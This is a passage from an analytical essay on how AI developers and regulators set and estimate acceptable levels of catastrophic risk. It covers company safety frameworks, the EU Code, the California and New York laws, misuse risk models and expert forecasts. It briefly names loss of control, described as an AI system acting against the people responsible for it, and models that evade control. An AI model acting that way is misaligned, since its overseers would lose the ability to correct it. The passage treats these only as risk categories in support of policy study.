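Both are plausible readings of ordinary English, but one result is 400 times the other. To get the result the writers intended, a reader needs to know what range each word stands for.

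The claim that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" also rests on four narrower claims. Two of these, about experience with earlier models and about the alignment assessment, support "unlikely", while the two about training support only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately reassuring findings can reasonably support a stronger conclusion together, but how much stronger depends on how much they overlap, as it did with DeepMind's tests of situational awareness. A reviewer could not tell from the phrase "very unlikely" alone how much overlap the writers had allowed for.

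Outside reviewers may have little evidence beyond a report's wording. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that their review is "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR did not change any of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

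Reviewers with this much access can check a company's reasoning but can't investigate its models themselves, so it matters a great deal how precisely the company states its conclusions. If the company means 1 in 10,000 by "low" and its reviewers mean 1 in 100, they could appear to agree. If the report gave a number, the reviewers would notice that their own estimate was 100 times higher.

### When a range or a scale is enough

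A developer could accept all of this and still refuse to publish a point estimate of the risk. Decisions seldom require one. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the developer can show that the risk lies between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. The top of that range is 100 times the bottom, but it doesn't matter where the true value lies, because the whole range is below the limit.

Koessler and colleagues accept ranges, such as 1 to 5 per cent or 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, as a way to express a risk threshold. They also accept purely verbal thresholds, such as proceeding only if the risk is "low", but add that these appear to be very uncommon in regulation.

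An ordered scale works well if each step has a defined boundary and leads to a different action. The Health and Safety Executive's scale for individual risk has only three steps, but an operator can look up the boundaries and knows what the regulator expects at each one. Anthropic could keep its own words and define "very low" as, for example, a probability of catastrophe below 1 in 100,000 a year, and "low" as anything from there up to 1 in 1,000. Readers would then know that a model with "very low" risk was still below 1 in 100,000 a year, even if it was riskier than its predecessors.

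The company would also have to say what it would do at each step. It published system cards for new models under both ratings, so the change from "very low" to "low" did not by itself stop releases. Readers can't tell from the ratings whether "moderate" would have stopped them.

A range is harder to use when it includes the limit, but it can still inform a decision. Suppose a developer estimates the risk at between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 a year, and the limit is 1 in 100,000. The developer does not know whether the system passes, but its board can see from the range that the risk could be 100 times the limit and that more evidence might resolve the question. The board could delay the release, restrict it to fewer users, or go ahead and explain why. A developer that described the same risk only as "low" might never put that choice to its board.

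## Who sets the limit, and in what terms

A board can compare an estimate with a limit only if someone has set the limit. The developer, a regulator, a legislature, or some process that consults the public could set it. Whoever sets the limit also has to decide whether to express it as a probability of harm, a level of capability, or an increase over some baseline.

### Companies or authorities

Norway's petroleum regulations require each operator to write its own risk acceptance criteria for major accidents and environmental damage, on the principle that the operator is fully responsible for identifying and controlling hazards. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) object to this arrangement in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*. They argue from expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker weighs each outcome by its probability, that criteria written by industry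 would not in general serve society as a whole. If a country wants such criteria, they think the authorities should write them, as happens in Britain.

Some invented numbers show why the interests differ. Suppose a mass poisoning would do £2 billion of harm to the town, but the water company is worth £200 million and can't lose more than that. A second alarm would cost £1 million a year and cut the annual probability of a poisoning from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a reduction of 0.0009. Each year the alarm is worth

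0.0009 × £2 billion = £1.8 million to the town, but only

0.0009 × £200 million = £180,000 to the company.

A company that counted only its own losses should not want the alarm, even though the town should. If the company wrote its own criterion, it would have a reason to choose a limit it could meet without the alarm. An AI developer is in the same position if its system could do more damage than the developer could pay for.

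A company's limit can also be too strict for the public. The company might refuse a risk that society would gladly take, because it would get the blame for an accident while other people got most of the benefit.

This is a strong argument against letting companies set binding limits, but not against making them disclose the limits they already use. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that a company with no stated limit still sets one implicitly when it decides which safeguards are good enough, and that outsiders find an implicit limit hard to scrutinise. They add that a written limit lets people notice when the company weakens it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) similarly thinks that defining "unacceptable" makes the debate more precise, because people then have to decide how much risk they will accept.

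A developer that writes "we would release this system at a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 a year" is not claiming any authority over the public, and a regulator can reply that 1 in 10,000 is too high.

Regulators have a better claim to set a binding limit. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. But regulators don't always choose a number. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* compared how seven European countries handle industrial accidents and found large differences. Germany used a purely qualitative method that did not assess the frequency of accidents. Regulators who worked from reference scenarios also had trouble with poorly defined terms like "worst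 case", "worst conceivable" and "worst credible", as AI developers do with "severe harm".

A legislature has the clearest mandate, since voters can remove its members, but it is slow to revise a figure that turns out to be wrong. A public process would involve the people at risk more directly. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's report includes the principle that other people's activities should not significantly increase the natural risks of daily life without our personal consent. Nobody could collect individual consent for an AI system that criminals might use against anyone, so some group would have to consent on everyone else's behalf. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels of stakeholders. Such a panel could sensibly discuss how often an accident that kills fifty people would be too often, but it could not work out which score on a hacking test corresponds to that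 frequency, so the developer would still have to do that.

### Twelve company frameworks

Most leading developers have published a *frontier safety framework*, a policy for managing catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent. Two researchers divided the scoring and two others checked it. The median company scored 18 per cent overall, and the best, Anthropic, scored 34 per cent.

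SaferAI had helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. This is a conflict of interest, but it matters little for risk tolerance, where G42 was not among the leaders.

Almost all the companies scored below 10 per cent on *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk that a company is willing to accept. The exceptions were Meta (22 per cent), OpenAI (16 per cent) and xAI (13 per cent). Most companies had described some tolerance in words, but none had expressed one as a combination of severity and probability. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on what their tolerance should be.

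The companies that give figures give them only for the size of the harm, not for the probability of it that they would accept. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or an economic loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberterrorist attack on a power grid that killed 500 people, injured nobody else and cost $50 billion would exceed xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's.

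Google DeepMind, whose outside reviewers had so much difficulty with the term "severe harm", scored 10 per cent for its description in words. Its framework ties its capability levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". The framework sets no explicit risk acceptance criteria for its misalignment levels because, it says, those levels are exploratory and illustrative.

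If anything, the scores are too high. Meta got 75 per cent for describing its tolerance in words because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. That list doesn't define a tolerance, because it doesn't give the chance of each outcome that Meta would accept. On the criterion about probability, Meta got 10 per cent for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks.

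Stelling and colleagues also measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. A company could earn a high score for defining its risk tolerance by openly accepting a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing a thousand people. But journalists and regulators would notice such a monstrous limit at once, which is a good reason to make companies publish their limits.

The study covers only what the frameworks contain, so it would miss any stricter limit that a company keeps private. Some of the scores are also out of date, because Anthropic replaced its assessed policy with a new one in February 2026.

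### Capability thresholds and moving baselines

Most frameworks use capability thresholds instead of a limit on risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out the circumstances that determine how likely it is. For example, if the police broke up the only terrorist group with a working laboratory, the risk from a model that could help with biological weapons would fall, but the model's test scores would stay the same. A company that looks only at capabilities also finds it harder to justify how strong its safeguards should be, because it has not connected them to any particular accident.

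Some harms may never show up in a capability test. A model that helps employers sort job applications could discriminate against thousands of people without being especially capable at anything.

Companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some stop development or release when a model crosses a threshold, while others strengthen their safeguards. Two companies could both report that their models had crossed a threshold for cyberattacks, and one would cancel the release while the other hired more security staff.

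The other common substitute is marginal risk, which developers have measured against several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model is acceptable. Suppose that in a world without AI, a country would have a 10 in 10,000 chance each year of a cyberattack that kills ten or more people. The AI models already on sale have raised this to 20 in 10,000. A new model would raise it to 21 in 10,000, and its developer allows no release to add more than 2 in 10,000. The new model is within the limit if the baseline is the current risk, but exceeds it if the baseline is a world without AI, because the increase is then 11 in 10,000.

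Compared with the models already on sale: 21 − 20 = 1 in 10,000, so the new model passes.

Compared with a world without AI: 21 − 10 = 11 in 10,000, so it fails.

The developer can fairly object to the comparison with a world without AI. It didn't build the other models, and cancelling its own would lower the risk by only 1 in 10,000. The models already on the market are a reasonable baseline for a company estimating what difference its own release will make.

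A limit on the risk each new model adds can fail when every company uses it. If five companies sell equally capable models, and attackers would switch to another if one disappeared, each company can truthfully report that its own model adds almost no risk, even if the five together have doubled it. Risk can also build up over time. Ten releases in a row could each add 1 in 10,000 and pass, raising the total by 10 in 10,000 without any company breaking its rule. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to the story of the frog in slowly heating water.

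Some companies have written such comparisons into their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let each company judge its safeguards against competitors' practices. In a policy it has since replaced, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, so the commitment might not apply if a rival's model already enabled the same attack.

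Marginal risk works better in European transport, where the GAMAB principle (named for its French initials) requires a new system to be no riskier than the existing state of the art. An engineer comparing a new signalling system with the one it replaces has years of accident records for the old one, and passengers have kept using it. When an AI company compares its model with one a competitor released last month, the baseline has no such record and nobody has decided that its risk is tolerable. A developer using marginal risk should therefore fix the baseline and its date in advance, and also set a limit on total risk.

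### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate *systemic risks*, roughly, large-scale harms to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out in detail how they can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this presumption a strong incentive to sign.

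Signatories must specify risk acceptance criteria and may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. For each risk, they must define measurable *risk tiers*, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also explain how they use the tiers and justify why this keeps the risk acceptable. They can use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks that the Code singles out: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

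Companies must define the tiers in terms of the model's capabilities. Adding estimates of risk is optional. A separate measure requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do this in words or numbers. For example, "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" is sufficient, and so is a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros.

A company that follows the European Commission's Code therefore has to estimate a probability, at least in words, but does not have to set a limit on it. The Code only requires the company to take its estimate into account. CSET describes the procedure as comparing risk estimates with tiers that the company defined beforehand, which would be a good procedure but is more than the Code requires. If all the company's tiers concern hacking ability, it has no tier to compare an estimate of "unlikely" with.

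The duty to justify the tiers is more promising. A company has to explain why a model below a certain tier poses an acceptable risk, and it would struggle to do this convincingly without saying what risk it accepts. It also has to add a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. To decide whether the margin is large enough, it needs to know how much risk it will accept. A strict regulator could use these duties to push companies to set a limit, even though the Code doesn't explicitly require one.

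The Code also requires a judgement about the *overall* systemic risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' frameworks often don't say how to add up different risks, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Other industries sometimes allow a greater risk in one place if an operator achieves an equal or larger reduction elsewhere. Doing this with AI could be unfair. If a company increased the risk of its model being used for biological weapons but made it better at stopping bank fraud, some people would be more likely to die in an epidemic while others would lose less money to fraud.

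The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that tiers could instead classify systems by their expected harm. This would take probability into account, but it would treat a 1 in 100 chance of killing 100 people the same as a 1 in a million chance of killing a million people, since both come to one expected death. A regulator that is especially concerned about mass deaths, as the British one is, would want to put them in different tiers.

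CSET observes that companies choose their own acceptable level under the Code, and that fixing the level in advance stops them from adjusting it just before a release. This helps, but companies are allowed to update their frameworks, so a company that disliked its test results could try to loosen a tier afterwards. It would have to record how and why in a changelog, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office could then challenge the change. The public might never learn of the change, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only in limited circumstances.

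The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and recalling models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Two months later, the Commission does not appear to have published any decision on whether a company's tiers are good enough. Ziosi and colleagues find that the Code gives high-level examples of risk estimates, but that companies lack specific guidance on how to present them.

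### California and New York

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" of certain harms. The threshold is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, or $1 billion in damages, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The definition also refers to expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human intervention, and models that evade control.

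The definition sets a severity but no probability. Suppose a developer estimates that one model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of contributing to 60 deaths and another has a 1 in a million chance. Both risks are foreseeable, since the developer has estimated them. Most people would call the larger one material, but lawyers would have to decide whether the smaller one is material without a probability threshold in the definition.

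The definition identifies the risks that a developer has to write about, but it doesn't say how much catastrophic risk the developer may impose. According to the law firm Davis Polk, California's and New York's laws both require large developers to publish a framework that sets out their approach to establishing thresholds for catastrophic risk, which leaves the choice of threshold to the company.

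California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers an incentive to make vague commitments, because it would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable" than a promise to keep the annual probability of 50 deaths below 1 in 100,000. A minimum standard for what a framework must contain would remove that incentive.

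New York's law has moved closer to California's, and the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. An earlier version of the New York bill used a narrower standard for liability, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities (Future of Privacy Forum). The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but it too leaves the tolerated probability unspecified.

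New York has one advantage over California because its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that, as Pozza and colleagues note, can make rules. It is uncertain whether the office has the power to set a maximum probability of catastrophe. If it does, New York could get a limit from a public authority without passing another law. Nobody can have broken the New York law yet, and California does not appear to have announced a penalty over a developer's risk thresholds.

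### What a sketch could use today

A sketch's author could already use the definition of severity that California and New York have adopted, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. It is better than "severe harm" and saves the author from inventing a figure. The definitions from OpenAI and xAI would also work, but an author who used one would have to explain why a company's view of severity should count for more than a legislature's.

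The European tiers would fit easily into a sketch that relies on an inability argument, since the developer already tests capabilities. They would improve the cyber template if the author also justified the tier in terms of risk, as the Code requires. Without that justification, the sketch would have a pass mark but still no criterion for acceptable risk.

None of these sources gives a tolerated probability. The author could write the top-level claim as: *in any one year, the probability that this system materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people is below P*. This is close to the form of threshold that Koessler and colleagues proposed, with the harm specified and P still blank.

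For an illustrative P, the author could borrow a figure from another industry. The Health and Safety Executive's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year also concerns accidents that kill 50 or more people, so the severity is similar, although California counts serious injuries too. The scope differs because the British limit applies to a single industrial site. If 100 sites were all at the limit, there would be one such accident every 50 years on average. An author who borrowed the figure would have to decide whether it covered one model, everything one company sells, or every frontier model in use, and should label that choice as their own until a public authority makes a better one.

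## Whether the probability of harm can be estimated well enough

Someone with the authority to set P can choose its value, but whether a particular system's probability of harm stays below P is a question of fact. Several groups have now tried to answer questions of this kind. Most have worked on misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, partly because estimates can start from records of ordinary crime.

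### Attempts, success and damage

The usual model multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the damage per success. Suppose that criminals make 100 attempts a year at some kind of cyberattack. Without the AI system 1 per cent succeed, with it 1.5 per cent do, and each success costs the victim $10 million. The system then adds

100 × (0.015 − 0.01) × $10 million = $5 million a year

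in expected damage. But victims never notice many of the failed attempts, and the cost of a success varies enormously. If the number of attempts and the damage could each be ten times lower or ten times higher, the answer lies anywhere between

10 × 0.005 × $1 million = $50,000 and

1,000 × 0.005 × $100 million = $500 million.

The top of this range is 10,000 times the bottom. A regulator could still use it to decide whether the release was acceptable if the limit were $10,000 or $1 billion a year, but not if it were $5 million. Comparisons between safeguards are much less affected by this uncertainty, because a safeguard that halves the increase in the success rate also halves the added damage, wherever in the range the true figure is. A developer could therefore use the model to choose between two safeguards without being able to tell whether the release was acceptable.

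The figure of $5 million is also a poor summary of the range. If the low, middle and high values are equally likely for both quantities, the average number of attempts is 370 and the average damage is $37 million, which gives

370 × 0.005 × $37 million = about $68 million.

That is nearly 14 times the result from the best guesses. A developer who multiplies best guesses can understate the expected damage without meaning to mislead.

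The half-point rise in the success rate, treated as known so far, is also hard to measure. A trial would need nearly 8,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. The AI system might also attract new attackers by making the attack easier. If attempts doubled to 200, the system would raise expected damage from $10 million to $30 million, an increase of $20 million instead of $5 million.

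### An estimate from safeguard tests

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a model of this kind into a complete safety case. Clymer also co-wrote the 2024 paper that suggested a limit of 0.1 per cent. The imaginary assistant in the example would be dangerous without its safeguards, so the developer can't use an inability argument and has to show that the safeguards keep the risk low. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

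The developer pays testers to try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how long they take. To turn these times into a risk, the model uses the formula

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage per success. The integral is an average success rate. It weights p(t), the chance of success after working for a time t, by f(t), which describes how common it is for attackers to spend that long. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

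The tests show only how much extra time attackers need because of the safeguards. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long attackers persist, and how likely they are to succeed without AI. Experts also use capability tests to help estimate how likely attackers are to succeed with an unsafeguarded assistant and how many requests they would make.

These judgements can matter more than the tests. Suppose that an attacker with an unsafeguarded assistant has no chance of success for the first 30 days and a 5 per cent chance from then on. If 40 out of 100 attackers a year persist for 30 days, two succeed on average. Testers then find that the safeguards add 20 days of work. Given that same test result, the expected number of successes falls to 0.5 a year, a 75 per cent reduction, if only 10 attackers would persist for 50 days, but to 1.5 a year, a 25 per cent reduction, if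 30 would.

Clymer and colleagues compare the estimate with a limit, T, but don't give T a value or specify whether to measure harm in deaths or money. They do tell the developer to convert verbal risk levels into numerical ones before building the case, so their example, unlike the cyber template, has a place for both a limit and an estimate.

With both a risk threshold T and a numerical estimate of risk, a developer can answer questions that it couldn't answer by calling the risk "low", such as how quickly it must correct a dangerous deployment. In one simulation with example inputs, the risk rises above T three months after the safeguards suddenly fail completely. A developer that promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month would therefore be quick enough. One month might be too slow if T were lower or if more attackers were already halfway through their attempts.

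The model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false, but think that developers can make all of them conservative, meaning that they err towards overestimating the risk. Being conservative is harder than it sounds. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. In the earlier example, the AI system doubled the number of attempts from 100 to 200, and added $20 million of damage. A cautious developer who entered 200 attempts would get only

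200 × 0.005 × $10 million = $10 million,

because the model also applies the higher number to the world without the assistant. The developer would have to enter 400 attempts to get the right answer.

Overly cautious inputs cause the opposite problem. If four of them are each three times too high, the estimate is 81 times too high, and a harmless system may fail. Clymer and colleagues warn about this kind of "crying wolf". They call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That is a fair defence of using the model to find out which inputs matter most, but a much weaker argument that the risk is below T, since the only evidence their safety case cites that the inputs are conservative is "expert assessment".

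### Nine models of cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI have tried to fill in such inputs for real crimes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage. An attack succeeds only if all of its steps do, so the probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of the steps.

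For each attack, the team first estimated these quantities for a world in which AI gives criminals no real help. They used police reports, industry figures and case studies, and had an expert review each model. They then estimated how the quantities would change if attackers had full access to an AI system of a given ability. They measured ability with two benchmarks of 40 tasks each, Cybench (puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (real software flaws).

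No data connect a score on a hacking puzzle to a criminal's chance of getting into a company's network. The team therefore used *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. An earlier SaferAI paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), justifies the method by the lack of precedents and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it for power plants.

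Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part. For each quantity and each level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed and revised their answers. A single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team instead instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts.

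The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. The estimates were higher still for a future system that could do every task in the benchmarks. AI raised the risk in some scenarios mainly by increasing the number of attackers, and in others mainly by making attacks more successful or more damaging.

For state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk went down. One explanation, from the simulated experts, was that current AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that the language model gave narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the estimates by cutting off the rare, very expensive attacks. Suppose nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $100 million, an average of $10.9 million. An estimator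 who doubles the typical cost to $2 million but leaves out the tenth attack will report that the average damage has fallen by more than 80 per cent.

The ransomware scenario shows how far the simulated experts can differ from real ones. On the probabilities, the language model's answers were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. On quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, they were up to 70 per cent lower. Three quantities that are each 70 per cent too low make the total

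0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

of what it should be, or about 37 times too low. In the study itself, the increase in total risk that the human experts estimated was in places more than ten times as large as the one from the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated estimates may be systematically too low, and eight of the nine scenarios depend on them.

The human experts were not obviously right either. One gave a value a third of the starting figure for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard benchmark tasks. Rare disasters also dominated the humans' estimate of total risk, pushing the average above the middle half of the results. In the simpler calculation above, the same effect turned $5 million into $68 million.

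Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but consider the results useful for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. They hope that publishing the details will let experts see exactly where they disagree. The results for "current" AI are now a year old, and commercial models have improved a great deal since.

### A floor under the risk

A risk model covers only the attacks that its builders thought of and had time to estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 experts saw many current methods as effectively giving a lower bound on the risk. Murray and others from SaferAI co-wrote the paper, so they are partly acknowledging a limit of their own work.

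A safety case has to show that the risk is below a limit, which requires an upper bound. Adding up the expected damage from nine kinds of attack gives only a lower bound. If that sum already exceeds the limit, the system fails, because other attacks can only add to the damage. If the sum is half the limit, attacks that nobody modelled might still push the total over it. The present models are therefore better suited to arguing against a release than to defending one.

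Even the lower bound holds only if its component estimates are right, and some of SaferAI's simplifications raise the overall estimate. The models assume that attackers face no safeguards and that defenders do not react. We don't know whether these assumptions raise the estimate more than the missing attacks lower it.

The parts can also depend on each other. If two steps of an attack each succeed 10 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both succeed 1 per cent of the time. If the same skill decides both, they could both succeed as much as 10 per cent of the time. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related, and that most current models treat the inputs as independent. SaferAI's cyber models deal with part of the problem by using estimates of each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded, but they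 do not link the number of attacks to the damage.

### Asking for the total instead

Another approach, which might seem simpler, is to show the experts a new AI system and ask how much damage it will do in a year. They may know far more about the system than two benchmark scores convey. They can also allow for reactions that a fixed model ignores. For example, more criminals will take up an attack that becomes very profitable, and if losses grow large enough, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Any one of these reactions could change the total damage more than an error about a single step.

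SaferAI's researchers reply that experts found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that a broad question lets each expert picture a different attack. If one expert imagines a gang extorting dentists and another a national power cut, their different answers don't show that they disagree. The researchers also cite older studies in which people made better judgements when they broke a quantity into parts, though they concede that this may not apply to models like theirs. Their main aim is to learn where the risk comes from, which a single total doesn't show.

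The last of these is the best reply. The ease of agreeing on narrow questions is a weaker reason, because experts who agree on the answers may still disagree about how to combine them. Two experts may agree on 100 attempts, a 1.5 per cent success rate and $10 million per success. But if one expects banks to close the loophole within a month and the other expects a thousand imitators, they disagree about the risk, and the model leaves that disagreement out.

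The comparison with nuclear power also favours the critics. The 1975 American reactor study broke a nuclear accident into smaller events that engineers could observe, such as the failure of a component. In the cyber models, many of the inputs are expert judgements with little data behind them, so multiplying them adds less to what the experts already believed.

SaferAI would like to check the two methods against each other but has lacked the money and the experts' time. The comparison would be worthwhile because, if the model gave $5 million and the same experts directly estimated $50 million, someone could look for what the model had missed. Until someone compares the methods, nobody knows which is more accurate for AI risk. The detailed model is more useful to reviewers, because a total alone gives them nothing to check.

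The critics think cyberattacks and *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against the people responsible for it, are very different from nuclear accidents. SaferAI's researchers are less sure about cyberattacks but agree about loss of control, where there is no population of attackers to count and no standard list of steps. SaferAI takes a more qualitative approach to this risk, a significant concession from a group whose main purpose is to make AI risk management more quantitative.

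### The forecasters' record

All of these methods depend on the quality of people's judgement, and the best evidence about that comes from biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 per cent. The median rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that language models gained several further abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

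The median does not show how widely forecasters disagree. The institute later put a similar question to 77 people: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the results. The median for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, this time for an outbreak that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. But a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 per cent (about once in 20,000 years) or less, and a quarter said 1 per cent (about once a century) or more. The higher figure is 200 times the lower one, and half of the answers were at or beyond these two figures.

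The same people also predicted the result of an experiment, which provides a check on their judgement. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use language models from the summer of 2025. Parry and colleagues compared the forecasts with the share of novices who completed all three of the most important tasks.

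| Median forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All the groups in the table expected the language models to help, but the trial found no significant effect. The virus specialists did worst, although Parry and colleagues warn that the ranking is based on small groups. The trial was also small. Its percentages correspond to about five successes against four, so it could not rule out that the language models had doubled the success rate. But the forecast of 27 per cent was clearly wrong, because it would have meant about 20 people succeeding.

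Experts do not always overestimate AI, so lowering all their estimates would be a mistake. Parry and colleagues note that AI systems have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected. People seem to have underestimated how well the models would do on tests and overestimated how much that performance would help a beginner at a laboratory bench. A safety case needs an estimate of how much models help beginners, which might be different for models newer than those in the trial.

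Learning the result made little difference to the forecasts of an outbreak. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. A small change may be reasonable, since the trial covered only some of the skills involved and the question also included accidental leaks from laboratories. Still, learning of a fivefold error about the only part anyone had tested lowered the median by only a third, so most of the estimate must rest on untested beliefs. The forecasts were closer together in the second survey, but the participants had seen each other's answers by then, and closer agreement may not mean greater accuracy.

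Even estimates this poor can be useful if they are far enough from the limit. In the 2025 study, the further abilities added 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk. If that were a thousand times too high, the added risk would still be about 1 in 83,000 a year, well above a limit of 1 in 10 million on the total risk from language models. But the estimate is too close to a limit of 1 in 100 for anyone to tell whether the risk exceeds it.

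### Harms with records and harms without

Probability estimates seem most usable for common cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cybersecurity experts, who can draw on decades of data about breaches and software flaws, with biosecurity experts, who have no such record and must reason about attacks that have not happened. If a risk model predicts that ransomware losses among small firms will triple within a year and they rise by only 10%, its builders will soon see the error and can correct the model. For phishing and ransomware, a developer could reasonably use such a model to compare safeguards, and perhaps to give a rough estimate of total risk with a wide range.

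This advantage may not last. According to Jackson and colleagues, sources already disagree widely on how much damage attacks cause, and databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI was involved. As more criminals use AI, it will become harder to tell what they would have achieved without it, so researchers who want a baseline should collect the data now.

Records of ordinary cybercrime are much less useful for estimating the probability of attacks that do not yet happen. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers targeting the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The number of such attacks without AI is zero, so the number with AI can't be found by multiplying that baseline, and someone has to guess a starting figure. A developer might therefore have a decent estimate for the theft of customer data and a nearly worthless one for a national blackout,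 even though both are cyber risks.

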